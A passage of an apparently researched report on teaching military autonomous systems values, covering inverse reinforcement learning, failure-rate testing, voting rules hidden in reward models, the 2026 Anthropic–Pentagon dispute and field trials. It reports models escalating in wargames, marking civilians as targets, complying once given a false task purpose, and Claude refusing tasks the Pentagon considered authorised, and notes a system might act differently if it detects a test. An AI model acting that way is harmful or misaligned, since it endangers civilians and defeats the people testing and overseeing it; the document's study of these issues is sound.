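| Zhang and colleagues | Safe demonstrations | A known reward, demonstrators who do nearly as well as the rules allow, and an accurate model of movement | On five robot tasks, 35 to 97% fewer violations than an earlier method that also learned from possibly unsafe behaviour |
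| SafeQIL | 40 human demonstrations per task | A known reward, and unfamiliar states that are probably unsafe | On four tasks, safety costs 30 to 92% lower than without constraints |
| Li and colleagues | Comparisons and safety labels | A known reward, and judgements without errors | Average cost within the limit on six robot tasks and two highway tasks; the standard model exceeded it on all but one |

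The tasks and baselines differ, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods. SafeQIL did worse than the human demonstrators, who had no safety costs on any of the four tasks. On two of them, SafeQIL also earned negative reward, compared with 14.1 and 7.5 for the human, so although it broke fewer rules, it was failing at the task. In maze tests by Zhang and colleagues, vehicles that followed the learned constraints still spent 4 to 9% of the time in forbidden areas. Some of that came from imprecise steering, because vehicles given the true constraints also clipped corners in three of the four mazes. Li and colleagues limit the average cost, which would allow an occasional disaster if enough other trips were safe.

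An army with years of safe convoy logs and a clear delivery target has roughly the data that Zhang and colleagues need. Inferring constraints would be most useful for finding rules that drivers follow but never mention, which an officer could then confirm or reject. If the army already knows about a hazard, writing the constraint down is simpler and more reliable than inferring it.

### What can be proved

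Some guarantees are available before the vehicle drives at all. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to bound what is lost by using the vehicle's policy in place of the best policy for the demonstrator's true reward. The procedure has four steps:

1. Use Bayesian IRL to sample, say, 1,000 rewards that could explain the demonstrations.
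2. For each reward, calculate how far the vehicle's policy falls short of the best possible policy.
3. Sort the 1,000 shortfalls from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 961st as the bound.

The 950th smallest shortfall is the usual estimate of the level that the shortfall stays below under 95% of probable rewards. Using the 961st instead allows for chance in the sampling and makes the bound 95% reliable. If the vehicle's chosen road is the best one under 940 of the rewards, those 940 shortfalls are zero, and the bound is the 21st smallest of the other 60. If the bound is too large, the army can record more demonstrations and repeat the calculation. The engineer must also fix the scale of the weights, because doubling every weight would double the shortfall.

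An alternative is to assume the worst about the driver's values. The driver in the earlier example averages 1.8 hours and 0.6 km of farmland per trip, while a vehicle that always takes route A averages 2 hours and no farmland. If the sizes of the two weights add up to 1, the vehicle can fall short of the driver by at most 0.6 points. That would happen only if the driver's sole aim were to drive over crops, which is absurd. Brown and Niekum's bound gives more weight to rewards that fit the demonstrations. It also allows for an imperfect driver, and they report that it needs several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds.

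The 95% is a probability over rewards calculated from the model of the driver, so the bound may be wrong if the driver doesn't choose in the noisily rational way or if the reward depends on a feature the engineer left out. Without demonstrations near water, the probabilities for the weight on water come almost entirely from the engineer's prior. The bound also leaves out the worst 5% of rewards, where a disaster is most likely. For larger problems, an engineer could draw the samples from QVIRL, by Bajgar and colleagues, though it appears less accurate at the extremes, on which this bound depends.

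Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, address the narrower question of whether the values a machine has already learned agree with a person's. They compare their check to a driving test with as few questions as possible. The machine passes if every policy that is best under its own reward is also best under the person's, even if the two rewards differ.

Two questions are enough to test the supply vehicle. Suppose an officer's penalties are 1 point per hour and 0.80 points per kilometre of farmland. This officer prefers route A to route B and, in the new valley, the fast road to the slow one. If a vehicle gives the same two answers, its penalty per hour must be more than its penalty per kilometre but less than three times as much. Any such vehicle will choose the officer's road in both valleys, even if its penalties are 2 points per hour and 1 point per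 kilometre. The vehicle must state a definite preference each time, because one that scores every road at zero could also pick the officer's road by luck.

The proof requires that the officer's reward is known and that the machine maximises a reward built from the same features. It also assumes that the machine's answers reflect the reward it acts on, and an army can't be sure of this if the system might detect a test. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible if the tester can only ask which action the machine would take. A vehicle that picks the wrong road at random once in a thousand trips would usually pass a short test of this kind. Brown and colleagues also give initial theoretical results showing that two designed environments can be enough to verify agreement across infinitely many others, if the tester can observe the machine's whole policy in both.

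### How many clean trials are enough

A policy built on a large neural network is unlikely to satisfy these assumptions exactly, so an army also has to run the vehicle and count failures. Suppose each trip fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trips all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

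(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n

| Failure rate the army wants to rule out | Clean trips needed | Time at 20 trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years |

A single failure raises the last requirement from 30,000 trips to about 47,000. Even a good vehicle can fail the test: one that fails on average once in 100,000 trips, a tenth of the target rate, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000.

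Civilian driving shows how much testing a safety claim can require. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, a company would need 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars are no worse. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would take about four years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing this would take more than 5 billion miles, or nearly 70 years for the same fleet. Companies can learn sooner from injuries and near misses, which are more common, but they then have to assume that fewer near misses mean fewer deaths.

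Simulated trips are much cheaper, and an army could run 30,000 overnight. But the resulting bound on failures applies to the road only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes failures there. If the simulator doesn't model mud, for example, even a million runs without a failure would provide no evidence about failures caused by mud.

### When conditions change or an opponent adapts

The calculation assumes that future trips resemble the tested ones. Suppose the vehicle completes 30,000 clean trips in the dry season, and 2% of its wartime trips then involve flooded fords. The tests don't rule out that it fails at every flooded ford. In the worst case its overall failure rate is just over 2%, about 200 times the bound from the tests. The army would need separate trials for flooded fords, snow, smoke, night driving and any other condition that might affect the result.

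Repeated trips on one road in one week also provide less evidence than the same number of trips in varied conditions. If the weather determines whether the vehicle fails, a thousand trips on the same dry day amount to one observation of the weather's effect. Retraining also limits the evidence, because the clean record belongs to the old policy. An army that updates the reward every month with new comparisons will never accumulate four years of trips on one version. It could rerun a fixed set of difficult situations after each update, which would catch old faults that return but could miss new ones.

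The calculation is even less reliable against an enemy. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is an average over the situations the vehicle happens to meet, and an enemy can choose the situation. Suppose the vehicle mistakes one unusual pattern of painted cloth for a road. It might never see that pattern in ordinary use, but an enemy who discovers the mistake can lay the cloth across every track. The failure rate on those tracks could then approach 100%, and every vehicle running the same software would have the same fault.

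An enemy who captures a vehicle or copies its software can test it too. Trying 30,000 situations gives the enemy a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000, and the enemy needs to find it only once. Even if a weapon met a legal standard for reliability in ordinary trials, we would therefore know little about how it performs against someone trying to make it fail. An army can hire its own specialists to search for such failures and record how much effort each discovery takes. That gives some idea of how hard the vehicle is to fool, but an enemy may search in ways the specialists did not consider.

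## Deciding whose judgement the system learns

Most of the methods described so far treat the people who supply the evidence as if they shared one set of values. When those people disagree, a single reward model must still rank every trip, so fitting it combines their conflicting judgements into one collective decision. The fitting procedure is in effect a voting rule, and the engineer often does not know which one.

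### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose 100 people with a stake in the supply run compare plan A, which sends the vehicle across farmland, with plan B, which sends it around. The 60 soldiers at the outpost would each gain 1 unit from plan A because supplies would arrive sooner. The 40 farmers would each gain 5 units from plan B because they would keep their crops. If everyone picks the plan that benefits them, the comparisons come out 60 to 40 for plan A. The Bradley-Terry model fits that split with a reward gap of ln 1.5, or 0.41 points, in favour of plan A, and a vehicle trained on this reward crosses the fields. Yet the total gain is 60 units from plan A and 200 from plan B. The comparisons don't record how much each person gains, so the split would be the same if each farmer stood to gain 500 units.

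Noise in people's choices can restore some of the missing information. If everyone follows the noisily rational formula with β = 1, the soldiers, who have little at stake, choose A only 73% of the time, while the farmers choose B more than 99% of the time. Plan B then wins 56 to 44. But with β = 3 the soldiers choose more consistently and plan A wins with 57 votes, so the result depends on how erratically people choose, which has nothing to do with the merits of the plans.

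In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as who made the comparison or which criterion they applied. They prove that whenever there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to each alternative. If people compare every pair equally often, this is the same as ranking by total wins, which put the wrong trip first when officers overlooked evidence in the cargo log.

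With two options, Borda count agrees with the majority, but adding a third option can change the winner. Suppose the engineer adds plan C, an even longer way round. The soldiers rank the plans A, B, C. The farmers, who also get their post from the convoy, rank them B, C, A. Each person compares every pair once.

| Plan | Wins if everyone is honest | Wins if the soldiers claim to prefer C to B |
|---|---|---|
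| A | 120 | 120 |
| B | 140 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

With honest answers, plan B now wins, although 60 people still prefer A to both alternatives and nobody prefers C to B. Plan B does have the larger total gain, but it wins only because the engineer added plan C, which was nobody's first choice. The last column shows that the soldiers can make plan A win again by lying about B and C. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters in general have this incentive to misreport.

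They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average gain from comparisons alone, however many it has. Comparisons give the right ranking if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, but that condition fails here because crop damage affects farmers and soldiers very differently. Numerical ratings could reveal the average if 5 units mean the same to everyone and nobody exaggerates. The researchers add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

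An engineer can at least detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Their data combined two sets of comparisons of chatbot answers, one that rewarded helpfulness and one that rewarded avoiding harm. In one version, the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for the separate sets, but only 53% for the combined set. The drop revealed the conflict even though the data didn't label it. On requests designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Another of the new models, using a score near the bottom of each answer's range, did so 13% of the time and was only 2 percentage points less accurate at picking helpful answers. An army could use such a model to refer trips to an officer when it predicts wide disagreement.

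The analogy with elections has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites the objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can give endlessly many answers and changes as the data come in.

### Choosing the rule on purpose

Since training applies some voting rule anyway, an army should choose one deliberately. Majority rule is easy to explain and gives everyone an equal say, and with only two plans nobody gains by lying about which they prefer. But it would sacrifice the farmers' crops every time, however large their losses.

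Giving some people's judgements more weight can correct this. In the example, plan B wins if each farmer's comparison counts for more than one and a half times a soldier's. Extra weight for experts is easiest to defend on questions of fact. A mechanic knows better than a clerk what a rough track does to an axle, but has no special authority over what a crop is worth. The person who sets the weights may also decide the result before anyone votes.

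Separate models avoid averaging altogether. A unit that carries wounded soldiers and one that carries ammunition could each train a model on its own officers' judgements. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the US Department of Defense has begun something similar on a larger scale, with early deployments of leading AI models tuned for military use. But separate models can't settle a dispute over a shared action, such as which road the vehicle should take when the soldiers' model and the farmers' model disagree.

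With an adjustable model, someone sets the trade-off for each job. Before departure, an officer could choose the penalty for crossing a kilometre of crops. The army could even tune a triage system to one medic. This makes the trade-off visible and someone answerable for it. The farmers still have no control over the setting, and an officer under pressure may lower the penalty.

Written rules suit matters that shouldn't depend on how many people hold a view. A ban on driving across a cemetery applies whether 40 people object or four, and anyone can read and challenge it. Somebody still has to write the rules and interpret them in cases the writers did not foresee. For the supply vehicle, the most defensible arrangement is probably a few written limits, agreed with people outside the unit, and a trade-off that can be adjusted within those limits.

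Engineers could set that trade-off more easily if they knew how people's priorities differ. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates a grounding function from a value system. The grounding function measures how well each situation serves each value, such as speed or care for property. The value system is the set of weights that one person or software agent gives those values. In the supply example, soldiers and farmers could agree that a trip scored badly on care for property and disagree only about how much that matters. The method infers both parts from comparisons and demonstrations, but people must first name the relevant values.

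Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about drivers choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. They note that correlations between the values made individual drivers' weights harder to learn, just as the effects of time and crop damage could not be separated in the supply driver's record. Combining different people's value systems into a group decision is a separate step in the research they review. If the army learned that the soldiers put a weight of 0.8 on speed and the farmers 0.2, it would know how far they disagree but would still need a rule for settling the disagreement.

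### Preferences and what is right

Even a fair count establishes only what people prefer, so a majority of 60 to 40 does not weaken the farmers' claim to their crops. In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that facts alone can't entail a conclusion about what ought to happen, and *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies this to value learning. The supply driver's record didn't show the reasons for each choice, but even a complete account of what people choose and why would not show what they ought to choose.

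Defenders can reply that engineers don't need to derive values from facts, because they can assume a moral framework, such as maximising total benefit, and use the data only to estimate quantities within it. Spizzirri answers that this moves the problem, because the assumption is itself a moral commitment. He is right, but Armstrong and Mindermann had already concluded that inferring what people want requires normative assumptions. An army can state its assumptions openly, argue about them and revise them, but it can't do that with a voting rule it doesn't know it is using.

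Spizzirri also draws on Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, justice and mercy have no common scale. If so, no single reward function can fully represent them. Engineers can instead score each plan on each value separately and discard only the plans that another plan equals or beats on every score. But plans A and B would both remain, since one is faster and the other spares the crops. According to Spizzirri, choosing between them then requires hidden weights, an arbitrary pick or a person to decide every case. But a human commander choosing between the two roads has no common scale either. Spizzirri's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that any one choice is correct than to object to a machine choosing.

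His conclusion is also narrower than the objection suggests. He accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside monitoring, but considers it dangerous in autonomous systems that change the conditions its writers assumed. A supply vehicle on approved roads, with an officer watching, is much closer to the monitored tool.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

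Developers of a general language model make many of these choices before an army starts using it. OpenAI hired and instructed InstructGPT's raters, and Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over the limits that came with Claude.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he heads, was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Anthropic barred the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced these limits through its contract and safeguards in Claude, and that the Pentagon wanted permission to use the models "for any lawful purpose".

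The talks collapsed in February, and President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems. In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the Pentagon acted under two statutes, which led to two court cases. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

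On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends on its actions. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the version of Claude it had delivered, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

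Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in an interview that Anthropic remained a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

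OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and prohibits using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

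OpenAI says other protections make up for the gap. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps control of its safety filters, and its own security-cleared staff monitor the work. It also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes can't loosen the limits. On 2 March the two sides added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Cloud-only use keeps the model off the weapon, but a model in a data centre could still identify targets for any weapon with a working link to it.

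In July OpenAI published principles that do not completely rule out targeting. They require human judgement over the use of force, but people need not decide on every action if they make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 26 November that OpenAI still listed the same three contractual bans.

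### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that the law should determine how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier should not add its own restrictions. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms excluded battlefield management and weapons development, which he considers central to the department's supply chain. The Pentagon also denied wanting the uses at the centre of the dispute. According to DW, its spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon's position also has a practical basis, since a commander can't plan operations around a tool that may refuse a lawful order for reasons its developer chose.

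Anthropic agrees that the military should make operational decisions and says its two exceptions concern broad areas of use. Amodei argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that, in a narrow set of cases, AI can undermine democratic values. The reliability argument is stronger, because a developer knows how its model fails and has good reason to refuse a use for which the model is unfit. Its expertise gives it less authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow, though it can still decline to sell its product for surveillance.

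OpenAI says accountable democratic institutions, not a small group of private companies, should decide. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Democratic control is the best answer in principle, but contracts and developers' training choices will set many of the limits until legislators act. People in the country where the army is fighting also can't vote for those legislators, even though the law of targeting is meant to protect them.

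### How the models respond

Whoever sets the limits needs to know whether the models keep to them. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an early test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, one language model played eight countries that could negotiate, arm themselves or attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The one model without feedback training, a base version of GPT-4, was the most violent. This suggests that feedback training restrained the other models somewhat, but it did not stop them from escalating.

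Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) studied a narrower task with much newer models. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that the study tested 14 models from eight developers. The researchers created a fictional battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, ambulances and medics, and asked the models to mark targets in simulated drone images. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to plain requests, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79%.

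GPT-6 Astra did so in only 6%, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*, but the figure rose to 92% when the researchers gave a simple false account of the task's purpose. The 6% figure therefore reflects the wording of the request more than a firm limit. No automatic filter blocked any request.

In a second task, models reported whether people were visible in a series of drone images and then saw the results of strikes on the places they had reported. Most models kept reporting after seeing casualties. In one run, GPT-6 Astra worked through all 30 locations, although it saw images of the aftermath following 20 of its reports.

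Vals AI also tested models on real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. A US strike in February 2026 hit the school and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials, while OpenAI's three models never did. With so few trials, Opus 5.5's true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 82%, but even 51% would be alarming. The test does not show that Claude had any part in the real strike.

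The percentages count responses that marked at least one target, so they don't measure accuracy. Vals AI did not test the models in real US military workflows, where an authorised user might legitimately want such help. The results are most worrying when the user is not authorised, or when the models mark civilians, ambulances or surrendering soldiers, as they often did.

Claude's behaviour also changed greatly within a year. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to satellite images, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. Vals AI links the change to Claude's new constitution, which it says lacks the earlier version's emphasis on peacefulness. That may be right, but the models differ in many other ways, perhaps including their ability to read satellite images, and nobody has isolated the constitution's effect. Anthropic, which in October had announced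 rules against using Claude to build targeting software or to weaponise drones, called the findings "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards. An army that approved a model because of its developer's published rules, or because of tests on last year's version, could be badly wrong about how the current version behaves.

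## What military trials of these methods have shown

The most extensive evidence comes from off-road vehicles. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded work on Crusher, an unmanned vehicle that could cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Its planner assigned penalties to different kinds of ground, which determined, for example, how far Crusher would push through bushes to avoid a small ditch.

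Engineers originally set these costs by hand. Over more than three years, they made 145 changes to the structure of the formula that turned Crusher's own sensor readings into costs, and more than 300 changes to its parameters. In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) estimate that this work took hundreds of hours. They wanted to learn the costs from expert driving instead.

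### Learning Crusher's costs

Their method, LEARCH (short for "learning to search"), extends maximum margin planning to costs that are not a simple weighted sum of features. Both methods correct the costs by repeatedly comparing the planned route with the expert's, but LEARCH makes each correction by training a simple function. As Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell explain in *Learning to Search*, the method marks the cost of the ground as too low on the planned route and too high on the expert's. The function learns to predict these marks from the features of the ground, so the correction also applies to similar ground elsewhere.

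A correction of c multiplies the cost by exp(c), so a correction of +0.1 raises a cost of 10 to 11.1, and a correction of −0.1 lowers it to 9.0. The cost always stays above zero, so the vehicle can't gain anything by driving further. This prevents the mistake in the supply vehicle's fitted weights, which rewarded long journeys.

Crusher needed two sets of learned costs. For satellite and aerial images, experts drew example routes on the map. For the vehicle's cameras and laser scanners, operators drove Crusher by remote control, and the software treated each moment of the drive as a separate demonstration, limited to the ground the sensors had already detected. About 3 km of driving was enough because it contained hundreds of thousands of examples of ground to cross and millions of examples of ground to avoid.

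### Handling imperfect drivers

Experts often take slightly longer routes than necessary. Suppose an expert drives 120 m across a uniform field that the planner would cross in 100 m. The longer route has a higher total cost whatever positive cost is assigned to grass, so the basic algorithm keeps lowering that cost without ever matching the expert. Silver and colleagues gave the cost increases and decreases equal total weight, so that they cancel in this case. This change made little difference when the routes were generated by a planner but clearly improved the results when people drew them, which suggests that it was correcting for human error.

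Experts also make small steering errors. If someone drives too close to a few trees, the algorithm infers that driving through trees should carry only a small penalty. The researchers therefore let the software choose the best route within a narrow corridor around the recorded one. In one illustration, this tripled the learned penalty for trees. Making the corridor too wide worsened the results, because the software could then ignore the expert's route.

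Other parts of a recording can mislead because the expert learned something only later. An expert may drive into a dead end, see it and turn back, which makes the detour look deliberate in the recording. Silver and colleagues removed moments that even a very flexible cost function couldn't reconcile with the rest of the same drive. Removing about 10% of one drive slightly improved predictions on other drives.

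The filter could also discard good evidence. In the supply driver's record, it might remove the two fast trips carrying blood, because nothing in the recorded features explains them. Silver and colleagues recommend that a specialist examine the discarded moments, since they may show that the sensors are missing something important.

### Learned costs against hand-tuned costs

In a timed test on a 2 km² site, experts spent an hour labelling terrain and tuning costs by hand, but only 12 minutes drawing example routes for LEARCH. The learned costs also matched separate example routes better, with an error of 0.43 against 0.56 for the hand-tuned costs. Crusher later drove more than 600 km on learned maps in trials that the project's sponsor monitored.

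The researchers also sent Crusher round two courses of about 6 km, once with a learned map and once with a hand-tuned one. It drove slightly further with the learned maps, but the total cost of the ground it crossed was 23% lower on one course and 15% lower on the other. Crusher's onboard system calculated these totals using hand-tuned costs, so the learned maps did better even when judged by the method they were meant to replace.

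Silver and colleagues compared one hand-tuned and three learned cost functions for the onboard sensors over more than 150 km. The vehicle drove 295 short legs between waypoints with each function. The numbers of safety stops below are calculated from the published averages.

| Source of the costs | Average commanded speed | Direction changes per metre | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 m/s | 0.107 | 8 |
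| Learned with the long-range planner | 3.34 m/s | 0.081 | 16 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 m/s | 0.100 | 10 |
| Learned with the local planner, after adjusting the examples | 3.39 m/s | 0.082 | 9 |

Crusher's long-range planner doesn't account for how sharply the vehicle can turn. Costs learned with it were too low to keep Crusher away from obstacles once the local planner was steering, and safety stops doubled. Engineers therefore can't judge a learned reward separately from the planner that will use it. In the final version, the researchers first replaced each recorded path with a similar one that the local planner could drive. It was faster than the hand-tuned system and put less strain on the vehicle.

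It took far less human effort, but the trial doesn't establish that it was as safe. If stops occur independently, 9 stops against 8 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% lower to more than three times as high. A safety operator also supervised the vehicle, and nobody tried to deceive it.

### Teaching a robot in the field

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon wanted soldiers to be able to teach a robot new behaviour during an operation. *Robot navigation from human demonstration* (Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment, 2019) describes their use of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weight on each feature until the expected feature counts match those from the human driver's demonstrations. The features included maps of obstacles, roads and grass, and blurred copies of these maps that showed how close each one was.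 A small wheeled robot then drove routes of roughly 60 to 250 m, mostly in a training village.

They compared its routes with those of a person driving the same robot, measuring the average distance from each point on the robot's route to the nearest point on the person's. The alternative planner accounted for obstacles but not terrain.

| Behaviour | Demonstrations | Test routes in the village | Average distance, learned | Average distance, obstacles only |
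|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the edge of the road | 6 | 9 | 1.1 to 4.2 m | 1.5 to 5.9 m |
| Stay close to buildings for cover | 4 | 1 | 1.4 m | 5.2 m |
| Keep to the road edge but avoid danger zones | 12 | 3 | 0.8 to 1.7 m | 1.0 to 1.7 m |

The learned planner came closer to the person's route on eight of the nine road-edge routes, although all six demonstrations came from a different site. On the ninth, it did worse on average and left the road in one run, probably because the road was narrower and had less grass beside it. The researchers taught and tested the second behaviour, which they called "covert", within a few hours. The robot learned to stay near walls, but it had no feature for what an observer could see, and staying near a wall gives no cover from someone watching from a window.

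The comparison shows that the robot learned a specific behaviour from a few examples. It is weaker evidence that IRL is the best way to teach that behaviour, because the other planner couldn't distinguish grass from road and so couldn't follow a road's edge. An engineer could also have written a rule for following the edge, but Wigness and colleagues did not test one.

The researchers marked the danger zones on the robot's map to represent possible explosive devices. On one route the two planners had nearly identical average distances, 1.68 and 1.70 m. Yet in a run plotted in the paper, the learned route avoided the zones while the other passed extremely close to two of them. An average over a whole route hides these close passes, even though one could destroy the vehicle.

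In another test, the robot learned while operating. A person could take over with a joystick, and the software then spent up to 30 seconds updating the weights. After three demonstrations of driving along the road's edge, the robot still headed onto the grass, and a fourth demonstration corrected it. When danger zones appeared on the map, the robot planned a route through one. It avoided them only after two more demonstrations.

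This is the same problem as with the water hazard that no driver had encountered. Quick retraining is useful for preferences that a soldier can show more easily than explain, such as how close to drive to a wall, but it is a poor way to teach a robot to avoid explosives. A unit that knows where explosives might be should bar the robot from that ground.

### Directing drones

Demonstrations are harder to provide when the operator doesn't know in advance where the machine should go. *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) studied this problem in civilian search and rescue. Ten public-safety experts, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, planned a drone search of about 39 km² of mountains for a missing backpacker.

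Instead of drawing complete flight paths, the experts could mark points to visit or avoid, choose important features such as trails, and give directions such as "Go north of" an area they had outlined. The system, called RINAO, turned these inputs into weights on the features of the landscape. If the weights give a place a reward r, the probability that the operator marks it as a place to visit, given that they mark it at all, is

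P(visit) = 0.9 × L + 0.1 × (1 − L), where L = exp(r) / [1 + exp(r)]

L is the probability that a noisily rational operator chooses a place worth r over one worth nothing. The other numbers allow for a 10% chance that the operator marked the opposite of what they meant. With r = 2, L is 0.88 and the final probability is 0.80, so one mistaken mark has less influence on the result.

The researchers compared RINAO with Abbeel and Ng's IRL method, which learned from flight paths the same experts drew. RINAO took 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 14.0 seconds for IRL, and needed about 1.6% as many points. One expert said choosing a single flight path was hard, which suggests the paths were not very good evidence of what the experts wanted.

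The evidence that RINAO learned the experts' preferences better is much weaker. RINAO's average score was higher than IRL's on all four measures of agreement, but the difference was statistically significant on only one, where the scores were 0.18 and 0.17 out of 1. When the experts chose between pairs of flight paths, RINAO's choices matched theirs 57% of the time and IRL's 49%, and neither rate is high enough to justify sending out a drone unsupervised.

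RINAO also had a significantly lower error when experts rated individual locations (0.025 against 0.062). But the formula divides each squared error by the method's own variance estimate, so doubling that estimate would halve the error score even if the predictions stayed the same. Some of RINAO's advantage may therefore come from higher variance estimates.

In one example, the planner using the IRL reward followed a trail into an area that the expert had marked as off limits. For a military drone, such a boundary should be a constraint. No aircraft flew in the study, so it shows how people can express a mission's priorities but gives little evidence of how well a drone would carry them out. Ray and colleagues also limit their conclusions to public-safety experts working on this scenario.

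### Rewards in air combat

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020, eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s against one another. Lockheed Martin's program, which finished second, used reinforcement learning with rewards that its developers had designed using expert knowledge, not rewards inferred from pilots' behaviour. Close combat in a simulator suits this approach because the winner is clear. The result is evidence that reinforcement learning can find good tactics for a given goal. Such success is sometimes also taken as a sign that machines can learn a pilot's judgement, but it does not show whether a machine could infer what a pilot values.

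### In the Moment: a profile for each medic

DARPA's In the Moment programme addresses decisions that have no agreed score. It began with battlefield triage, where medics decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone at once. The programme measures how a particular medic makes difficult choices and sets an AI system to choose in a similar way. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe four attributes:

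- **Merit focus** is how far the medic gives priority according to patients' moral responsibility for what happened.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far the medic gives priority to patients more closely connected to the medic's own military unit.
- **Personal safety** is how far the medic puts their own safety first when treating patients could be dangerous.
- **Search or stay** is how far the medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating those already found.

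Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how one of the programme's contractors turned such a profile into decisions. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute and writes out its reasoning. The developers give it a few examples from military medicine to improve the ratings. The system then uses an ordinary formula to calculate the distance between each option's ratings and the medic's profile, and picks the nearest option. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents separating rating from choosing as a way to make the system's reasoning clearer.

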